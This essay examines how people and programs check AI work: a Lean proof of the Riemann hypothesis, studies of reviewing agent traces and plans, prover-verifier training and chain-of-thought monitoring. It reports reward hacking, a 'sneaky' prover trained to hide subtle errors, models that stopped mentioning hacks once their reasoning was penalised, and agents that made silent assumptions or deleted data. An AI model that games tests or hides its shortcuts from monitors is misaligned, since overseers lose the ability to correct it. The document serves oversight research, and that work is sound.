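On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, from 1859, is that certain points of a function all lie on one line, which has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. In August, Claude had proved only that more than 66% of these points lie on the line, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount. The full proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The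 Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks had confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

The kernel can check either version, so the shorter one adds little to anyone's confidence that the hypothesis is true, but people could read it much faster. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 47,000 hours to read, or more than 23 years of full-time work, while the shorter version would take about 211 hours, or a little over five weeks. These estimates assume that ten seconds is enough to understand a line of Lean, and someone could follow every line without seeing why the argument works.

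Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Tao had warned in August that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He argues that after a problem is solved, other mathematicians still have to digest the solution and build it into the theory they teach.

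People can do some of this quickly when the argument is short enough. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points that lie exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi recount that, on the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version they had verified themselves and explained which earlier ideas the argument depended on. The mathematicians' paper gave readers a reason to believe the result and a way to use its methods elsewhere.

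Mathematicians seem to agree about what helps understanding, even though it may sound too subjective to measure. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition and found extremely high agreement about which ones explained it best. Similar comparisons could show whether a rewritten AI proof is an improvement, though they would not test what readers learn from it.

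How much understanding a reviewer needs depends on how the theorem will be used. Some software tests whether a number is prime with a method that is guaranteed to be fast and correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that Alpöge's proof covers these functions, so a programmer who relies on the method needs to know only that the theorem is stated correctly and that the kernel accepted the proof. A mathematician who wants to extend the result to other functions has to know which steps depend on special properties of this family, and the kernel's acceptance of the proof doesn't show this.

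## Records of what an agent did

An agent that compares prices or books a repair leaves a trace, which is a list of the steps it took. Lean can check every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, but no such rules determine whether an agent's step served the user's purpose, so a person has to judge that. They often do so after the run has finished, because people hand work to agents so that they can do something else in the meantime.

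Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft whose agent operates a web browser, gives reviewers a fairly typical record:

| Part of the record | What it contains | What a reviewer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent proposed before starting | Anything the agent later did differently |
| Steps | A description of each click, search and page visit | The one step that matters among many that don't |
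| Summaries | A short account of each group of steps | A mistake inside a single step |
| Screenshots | The browser window at regular intervals | Anything further down the page |
| Final answer | The result and a summary of the process | Choices the agent made without mentioning them |

### Long records and short ones

Most steps in a trace don't help a person check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the result in 96 runs by web agents. The average run had about 12 steps, and only 3 of them were needed. The others were mainly failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation such as scrolling.

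Coding agents produce much longer records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions by real developers and found a median of 59 actions per session. The agent's final report made a median of four claims and referred to about one action in eleven. At 20 seconds an action, reading the full record of a typical session would take about 20 minutes, and few people seem to do it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, these developers relied more on spot checks and rules of thumb than on full review.

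Shorter records leave out things the reviewer needs. Suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on a rental site, and the agent replies with an address. A link to the site opens the page without the agent's filters and sorting, so the user can't see whether the agent searched the right city or included only student housing. A written summary might mention a student filter that the agent failed to apply.

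Zhang and colleagues built a tool meant to avoid both problems by showing only the pages the answer relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In a test with 14 people, it reduced time and effort on the tasks they completed correctly. That comparison leaves out the tasks they got wrong, so it doesn't show whether they missed fewer errors. The tool also found only 86% of the pages the researchers had marked as necessary, and a reader of the shorter record would have no obvious sign that a page was missing.

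Finding information in a trace quickly is a different skill from noticing a mistake. *AgentGUI* (2026) compares two trace displays by asking eight people 14 or 15 prepared questions about each run, but someone reviewing an agent's work also has to think of the questions.

### Assumptions that reviewers didn't notice

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and retry if they disliked the result.

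One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets, if they went four times a year. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

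The agent made other assumptions that affected the result. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents paid a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted default choices like these unless a participant had asked for something else, so these choices don't explain the high failure rate.

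These assumptions seem to have depended on which option was easiest on each site. On the aquarium's site, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, the agent consistently treated the family as non-residents. On a children's museum's site that listed all its prices on one page, it consistently treated them as residents. A reviewer could read every step of the aquarium run without finding the assumption, because the agent made it by leaving the box unticked.

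The trace could also be wrong. One participant asked for two side dishes with a pizza and read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two. That was the only failure in nine attempts at the pizza task. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna appetiser recipes from a website failed, usually because the agent didn't scroll down to them.

Some participants saw a problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it, so 10 wrong results out of 12 is not a false acceptance rate. Others had doubts but didn't pursue them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

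### A flowchart, linked citations and a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. *Linked citations* explained the answer in writing, with underlined phrases that the reader could click. A *checklist* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had completed. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made. All three displays linked to screenshots with the relevant details highlighted, and the full trace was always available.

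Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished runs. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers | Average time on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| Linked citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |

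Participants did best with the checklist on both right and wrong answers, so it didn't simply make them more suspicious. They also took the longest with it on wrong answers, perhaps partly because they found it hard to relate a list of requirements to what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, so some of the checklist's advantage may have come from reading the trace.

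Each display had a different set of three tasks, so the checklist may have had the wrong answers that were easiest to recognise. The percentages imply that people judged wrong answers 23 times with each display and were right 9 times with the flowchart and 15 times with the checklist. Each display had only two wrong answers, so one unusually obvious error could have produced that gap. The researchers decided during the study to accept "insufficient information" as a correct response to some tasks. The times include thinking aloud and typing explanations, so they are a poor guide to how long a check would take at work.

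On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four displays but rated it best for verifying an answer. They liked the checklist most, though one participant found it "not intuitive at all".

### More confidence without more detection

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They added the checklist and a short cited summary to the ordinary trace, and linked each requirement and assumption to the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this combined display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

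| | Ordinary trace | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The counts in the second and third rows follow from the paper's percentages and averages, though the paper doesn't state them. The rise from 73% to 77% is two more correct verdicts out of 48, both from fewer false alarms. The detection rate was 54% with either display.

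Confidence changed more than accuracy between the two displays. With the ordinary trace, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have asked for a second review whenever the first reviewer sounded doubtful. That difference disappeared with the combined display, so doubt was no longer a sign that an accepted answer might be wrong. This result rests on 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, and the confidence interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, so a larger study might find a much smaller effect.

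The saving of about 40 seconds on recognised errors is also uncertain, since its confidence interval includes zero. Access to the web may have hidden a benefit of the new display, because many participants did the task themselves, which works equally well with any display. Several said they wouldn't bother to do this in everyday life.

### Why ticks and tidy processes reassure people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process" themselves. A flowchart encourages people to judge an answer this way because it shows which actions the agent took but shows little of how well it carried them out. For the aquarium task, a flowchart might have boxes for finding the day prices, finding the price of a pass and comparing the totals, and these boxes would be the same whether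 the agent had found the child's ticket price or made it up.

Some participants took the presence of evidence as proof that an answer was correct. One accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others checked the easiest parts, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green check marks may have added to the false confidence in the third study, but they did not test this by removing the marks. They prepared the checklists by hand and marked a requirement as complete whenever the trace recorded it as complete, even if the agent had failed. A reader could easily mistake such a mark for the result of an independent check when it was based only on the agent's own claim. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident"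 because of its check marks.

Even a mark that comes from a real test can mislead people about how much the test covered. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, yet one said afterwards that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop is suggestive at best, but one good result may be enough to make a reviewer relax again.

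### Showing what the agent assumed and couldn't find

Participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. A trace records the option the agent chose, while an assumption such as "the family does not live in Washington" reminds the reader that there was another option. The reader can then decide whether that option matters, often using personal knowledge the agent lacked.

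Failed searches matter for a similar reason. If an agent can't find a price and estimates it, the estimate looks like any other number in the final answer. One participant preferred the checklist because it "showed what it seemed to be unable to find", whereas the other displays had conveyed unjustified confidence. The combined display therefore used a yellow question mark for a requirement the agent could not confirm and a red cross for one that the evidence contradicted. Shortening a trace can remove this information. Zhang and colleagues, for example, classed failed attempts as steps that a reviewer didn't need.

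The evidence that these lists help is still thin. It consists mostly of participants' comments and the unbalanced comparison, and the combined display, which included both lists, did not raise the detection rate. Participants in the third study said that assumptions would be more useful in daily life, when they would know what they wanted, than for somebody else's question with a fixed answer. A short list could also falsely reassure people, although two participants sensibly suspected that one was incomplete.

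A real product would need software to write the lists. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on a similar job. The researchers took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up, and cut each record off just before the objection. The models had to name the decision the user should have had a chance to confirm and point to the evidence for it.

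The models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions, depending on the model. AI also did worse on longer records. Averaged over three of the models, the figure fell from 67% for the shortest third of the records to 42% for the longest third. Sorting each record into requests, actions and responses before the model read it raised the figure for the longest records to about 53%. Models released since may do better, but a reviewer who relied on lists with this success rate would miss many of the decisions that mattered.

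Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a test of the connection to an online service passed only because the agent reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. Codex reported that the live connection remained unverified, which it had not done without the method. These five cases show that such a warning is possible, but not how often it would appear or how many false alarms would come with it.

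### Approving a plan before the agent starts

A plan is much shorter than a trace, and correcting it is easier than undoing a finished run. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans, using 248 participants and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Three of the plans were flawed. The researchers randomly decided which participants could edit the plans and which could approve or change each action as the agent worked. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

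Here are the figures for the 63 people who could do neither:

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

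Trust barely varied, while success ranged from 0% to 98%. Across all four groups, only 3% to 27% of people distrusted any given flawed plan. He and colleagues counted trust in a flawed plan as a mistake, which seems harsh for the credit card task, where the agent usually succeeded anyway. But the currency plan never worked without editing. It put two transactions into one step, and the system skipped one of them because it could carry out only one action per step.

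The trip to Japan shows the limits of reviewing plans. The plan was correct, but while carrying it out, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error nobody could have found in the plan. Letting people approve each action raised the success rate only from 6% to 23%, so most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

Editing raised success on the currency task from 0% to 10%, but it damaged plans that were already good. On the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. Over all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time with no human involvement and 56% when people could change both plans and actions, which also took more mental effort. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model, and a current one would avoid many of these failures. Better plans might make review even less useful, because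 people would have fewer flaws to fix and just as many chances to introduce new ones.

An agent may also depart from a plan after someone approves it. In the 2,646 coding sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a stated plan with the actions that followed, agents dropped an average of 28% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when the departures were larger. A reviewer who treated every departure as a warning sign would therefore raise many false alarms, since agents often have good reasons to change the plan once they have read the code.

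People can also step in while the agent is working. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. But one practitioner interviewed for the paper felt that following an agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

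*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that the choice of strategy affected people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. A good strategy may therefore prevent some harm even if it doesn't make people better at correcting mistakes.

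*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a compromise in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes as a single diff. The reviewer is interrupted less often and can judge related actions together. For the aquarium task, though, a diff of the finished spreadsheet would show the child's ticket price as one more added line and would not show that the agent had guessed it.

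## Training models to write solutions that others can check

Checklists, citations and diffs change how a model's finished work is presented. Developers can also train the model to produce work that people and programs can check.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first showed why it might be necessary to train models to write solutions that others can check. The researchers, then at OpenAI, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer, so unreadable writing barely affected its reward. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. At the start, people with 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right ones from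 wrong ones. As training went on, they became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

### Two conditions for checkable work

Kirchner and colleagues call the model that writes solutions the *prover* and the model that judges them the *verifier*. The prover's work is *checkable* if it meets two conditions. *Completeness* means that a helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it. In symbols, for every problem x:

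Completeness: correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every comparable prover s, if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0

h(x) and s(x) are the solutions that the two provers write, and v is the verifier's verdict, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). A verifier that rejects correct solutions breaks the first condition, and one that accepts wrong solutions breaks the second. Neither condition is much use alone, since a verifier that rejects everything, for example, is perfectly sound.

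A verifier is sound only if its false acceptance rate stays low whichever prover writes the solutions. Suppose a verifier rejects 95% of a model's usual errors but accepts any solution that ends with "substituting back confirms the result". Its false acceptance rate will appear to be 5% until a prover learns to add that phrase, and then it could approach 100%.

The condition covers only comparable provers, not stronger ones, because the aim is to decide whether to trust a model of a certain size and training. Neither people nor neural networks can meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a verifier that accepted most correct solutions and was hard to fool with a limited search.

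### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Their training method builds on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues called the prover-verifier game. It needs problems with known answers, which the researchers split into one half for the verifier and one for the prover. Each round then has three steps:

1. A small verifier studies a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
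2. The prover practises on its own half of the problems. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's study material, and both models start the next round from their original state.

One model plays both roles. In the sneaky role, it is prompted to "introduce a subtle flaw" as a study aid and warned that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

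The reward that worked best compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role:

R = c × r × V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise

V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score of the group, c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and r is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. (During training, scores can be any number, not just 0 to 1.)

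One of the paper's problems makes a convenient example. Two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the bill. They need three gallons, so each pays $75. With invented scores, a group of four solutions might earn these rewards:

| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
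| Clear, $75 | 3.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Muddled, $75 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| One wrong division, $100 | 2.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Several obvious mistakes, $40 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover learns to write more solutions like the first, and the sneaky prover learns to write more like the third. In the next round, the verifier is trained on examples of the third kind. If it now scores that solution at 0.5 and the others as before, the group's average falls to 1.125 and the solution drops below it. The sneaky prover's reward for that solution falls from +0.5 to −1, so it has to find a better way to hide its errors.

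Oddly, in the table's helpful role, a convincing wrong solution loses less than a muddled right one. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that under it the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize which role had written a solution instead of whether it was right. With the table's reward, a very small model could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing in the last. A verifier that judges by style has the same weakness as a reader who trusts polished prose, and training with the table's reward partly removed that weakness by making the two styles similar.

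Some of the sneaky prover's errors became subtler in later rounds. A first-round solution to a problem about three exams that took three hours in total added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. A later solution to the painting problem made only one mistake, dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to a fourth gallon and a bill of $100 each. However, another solution from that same later round made the more obvious error of treating November as having 11 days.

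The verifier's size affected the results. Training went similarly with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a verifier that had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with empty phrases about introducing "useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they acknowledge that better settings might have fixed training with both the smallest and the largest verifiers.

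They proved that, in an idealised game, the verifier and provers reach a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any solution, and it does not guarantee that training real networks will reach such an outcome. No person took part in the training, so whether the result helps people is a separate question.

### What people could judge in 45 seconds

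The researchers had 75 paid reviewers judge solutions from the helpful prover at the end of each round, the model before training, and the model trained only for correctness. Reviewers had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. Each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and got no feedback on their accuracy. The researchers dropped four reviewers whose verdicts were no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

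Reviewers became faster and more accurate from round to round, while the prover solved more problems correctly. By the last round, its answers were considerably better than those of the model before training, but only about as easy for reviewers to judge. This is an improvement over training for correctness alone, which made solutions much harder to judge.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. In an earlier pilot, 10 reviewers had a minute to judge each one. They labelled a fairly high share correctly, but that share fell in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so the fall could reflect tiredness as well as better disguises. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the disguises did improve, the same training makes the model better both at writing checkable solutions and at deceiving reviewers, and only the prompt determines which it does.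 They suggest using the sneaky solutions to train AI critics.

The pilot also included a version with no roles, in which the prover earned reward only for convincing a verifier that kept learning from its mistakes. This is closer to ordinary RLHF, which can make wrong answers more persuasive. The verifier became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly, so a better automatic judge doesn't necessarily make the writing easier for people to judge.

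The main experiment can't isolate the effect of form, because solutions from different rounds differed in their mistakes as well as their wording, and some mistakes may simply have been easier to spot. The researchers also report combined accuracy for right and wrong solutions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from catching more errors and how much from fewer false alarms. The 45-second time limit is also very short. Someone with ten minutes and a calculator could work out the paint bill without reading the solution.

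By the standards of late 2026, the work is mostly of historical interest. It covered one collection of school problems, and every training problem had a known answer. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that the trained model would also write clearly when solving problems without known answers, but they did not test this. The method also doesn't suit judgements that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a face.

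Later research has done more to clarify the theory than to add evidence from human checkers. In 2025, Hammond and Adam-Day studied when the stable outcomes of such games are valid proof systems. Zhang and colleagues object that most work in this area either uses verification to train a model or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. A person may get even a prescribed check wrong, and an honest model may fail to answer a fair question about a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyze a fixed model and allow for errors by both the model and the checker.

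### The legibility tax

The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when it has to write checkable solutions. Kirchner and colleagues found that their helpful prover was less accurate than the model they trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

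A drop in accuracy that large can cancel the benefit to oversight. Out of 1,000 answers, the more accurate model gets 200 wrong. If reviewers catch half of those, 100 wrong answers get through. The checkable model gets 400 wrong, so reviewers would have to catch 75% of them to let through only 100, and they would have 200 fewer right answers to approve.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might be too pessimistic because the model had to use the same text to work out its solution and to explain it. A person solving a hard problem fills a page with false starts, then writes a clean version for others. The researchers suggested that one model could solve the problem and another write up the solution.

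Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They trained a *solver* only to get answers right, then froze it. They trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's working in a checkable form without changing the answer. The verifier also judged the work of a sneaky translator, which had access to the right answer but wrote solutions supporting a different one.

The split loosens the completeness requirement. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be right every time, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the solution whenever the answer is right. A model that is often wrong can therefore still be checkable, as long as its wrong answers fail the check, and this is usually what a reviewer needs.

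They used much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues and tested them on 1,024 school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Translator, rewriting the solver's work | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but the comparison makes the translator look better than it should. The prompt gives the translator the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer. The translator only had to copy the answer to match it, and did so 99.8% of the time. The single prover had to write its checkable solution without doing any rough working first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. Its gap of almost 35 points is also much larger than the one in the original experiment. A fairer comparison would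 use a single model that does its rough working in private and then writes a solution.

More importantly, Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. The accuracy figures show that the translator didn't spoil the solver's answers, which is necessary for a useful translation, but they don't show whether anyone can use the translation to catch an error.

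### When the translation leaves out the reason

Kim and Lee call a translation *faithful* if its final answer matches the solver's. This requirement is much weaker than the word suggests, as one of their samples shows. The problem in that sample asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today.

| Step | Solver | Faithful translation, final round | Sneaky translation, final round |
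|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday: 42 | Included | Included | Included |
| Today: 3 × 42 = 126 | Included | Included | Included |
| Total: 42 + 126 = 168 | Included | Missing | Missing |
| Final answer | 168 | 168 | 126 |

The solver showed the addition, and so did the translator before its training, but the trained translator goes from 126 to 168 without explanation. Apart from small differences in wording, its text differs from the sneaky one only in the last line. To tell them apart, a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition, the step that the translation was supposed to make easy to check. This is a single example and the addition is trivial, but in a longer argument the missing step could be the one that is wrong.

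Conversely, a translation can supply a reason that the solver never had. Suppose a solver finds the answer to a problem in a file it wasn't meant to open, and the translator writes a derivation that leads to the same answer. If every step is valid, a reader can rely on the derivation for the answer, but it still gives a false picture of how the system behaved. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction between legibility, which lets a reader judge whether a solution is correct, and *explainability*, which concerns how the model arrived at it.

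A third difficulty arises when the solver is wrong. For oversight, the best translation of a wrong solution would make the mistake easy to see, but Kim and Lee's reward favors a fairly convincing translation over an unconvincing one. A translation that scores below average loses a flat two points. A convincing translation of a wrong answer loses points in proportion to how convincing it is relative to the translator's other attempts, but with groups of four attempts, this penalty is always less than two points.

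### Penalties that reach a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, usually with another model's help, to look for *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended, such as making a program skip its tests so that it appears to pass. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model on programming tasks. GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better when it had the model's reasoning than when it had only the model's actions and outputs. For one trick, ending the tests early, Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) gives detection rates of 95% with the reasoning and 60% without it.

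Written reasoning is an incomplete record even when nobody has tampered with it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers added hints about the answer to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse record of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of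 the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged the run by what the model wrote would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour was getting worse. As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start. It would have mentioned about 89 and left out about 11. If the total then rose by 26%, to 126, it would have mentioned about 80 and left out about 46. On these assumptions, the unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Hacking terms fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly.

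In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the process that set the reward, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in Gemini 4. Dragan and Popa cite the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

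An earlier OpenAI experiment had a similar outcome, with one important difference. Naru News reports that when researchers penalised a model's reasoning, the model cheated less often but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up a shortcut or just by not mentioning it, and, as with RLHF, training favours whichever change is easier to learn. The penalty can evidently reduce the behaviour it targets, but the developer can then no longer find out how much remains.

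Prover-verifier training also puts pressure on written reasoning, because the prover's solution and its working are the same text. Kirchner and colleagues warned in 2024 that such pressure might encourage a model to hide its intentions, and gave this as a reason to prefer a separate translator. In Kim and Lee's arrangement, the verifier's verdict shapes only the translation, so the solver's working remains available as evidence of what the solver did.

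However, a model's working can become unreadable even when training doesn't reward or penalize how it is written. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their first model without regard to its writing, and its solutions still became unintelligible. Developers may also not know how much control a model has over its own reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test that revealed it did not yet exist.

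## Requiring agents to deliver checkable work

Few organisations can retrain the models they use, but any of them can refuse work that arrives without the means to check it. A company could turn away pull requests that have no tests, and a journal could turn away statistical results without the script that produced them. The main proposals differ in what the agent has to hand over and who then checks it:

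| The agent hands over | Who or what checks it | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graph linking claims to evidence | People and programs, within a fixed budget | Building the graph | The evidence doesn't really support the claims |
| An artifact that suits the task, such as a picture of a web page | The user | Working out what the user needs to see | The artifact leaves out the part that is wrong |
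| Work that meets an agreed specification, with tests or a proof | A program, after people have approved the specification | Writing, reading and updating the specification | The specification is wrong or incomplete |
| A formal proof of a mathematical result | A proof checker, and a person who reads the formal statement | Computation and expert time | The formal statement differs from the published claim |
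| Answers to questions that a person chooses | That person | The person's time and attention | The questions miss the error, or the person misjudges an answer |

### Claims linked to their evidence

Qian and Ge would have agents deliver a *verification graph*, a fuller version of the table that exposed the mismatched test splits. They write it as A = (C, E, L, D, P, M):

| Part | Contents | In the example of the 5.8-point gain |
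|---|---|---|
| C | Claims, each small enough to check separately | "The baseline scores 52.3" |
| E | Pieces of evidence, each with its location | The line of a settings file that names the test data |
| L | Links between evidence and claims, such as "supports" or "contradicts" | A line in the log supports the score |
| D | Dependencies between claims | The gain depends on both scores |
| P | Records of how the agent produced the work | Tool calls and run settings |
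| M | Costs of checking | Seconds to compare two entries, 40 minutes to rerun the method |

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything in such a graph, so they also need a policy, π, that decides which check to run on which claim. The aim is to choose π so as to

maximise the expected value of AuditSuccess, subject to Cost_R ≤ B_R, Cost_C ≤ B_C, Cost_T ≤ B_T and Faith ≥ τ

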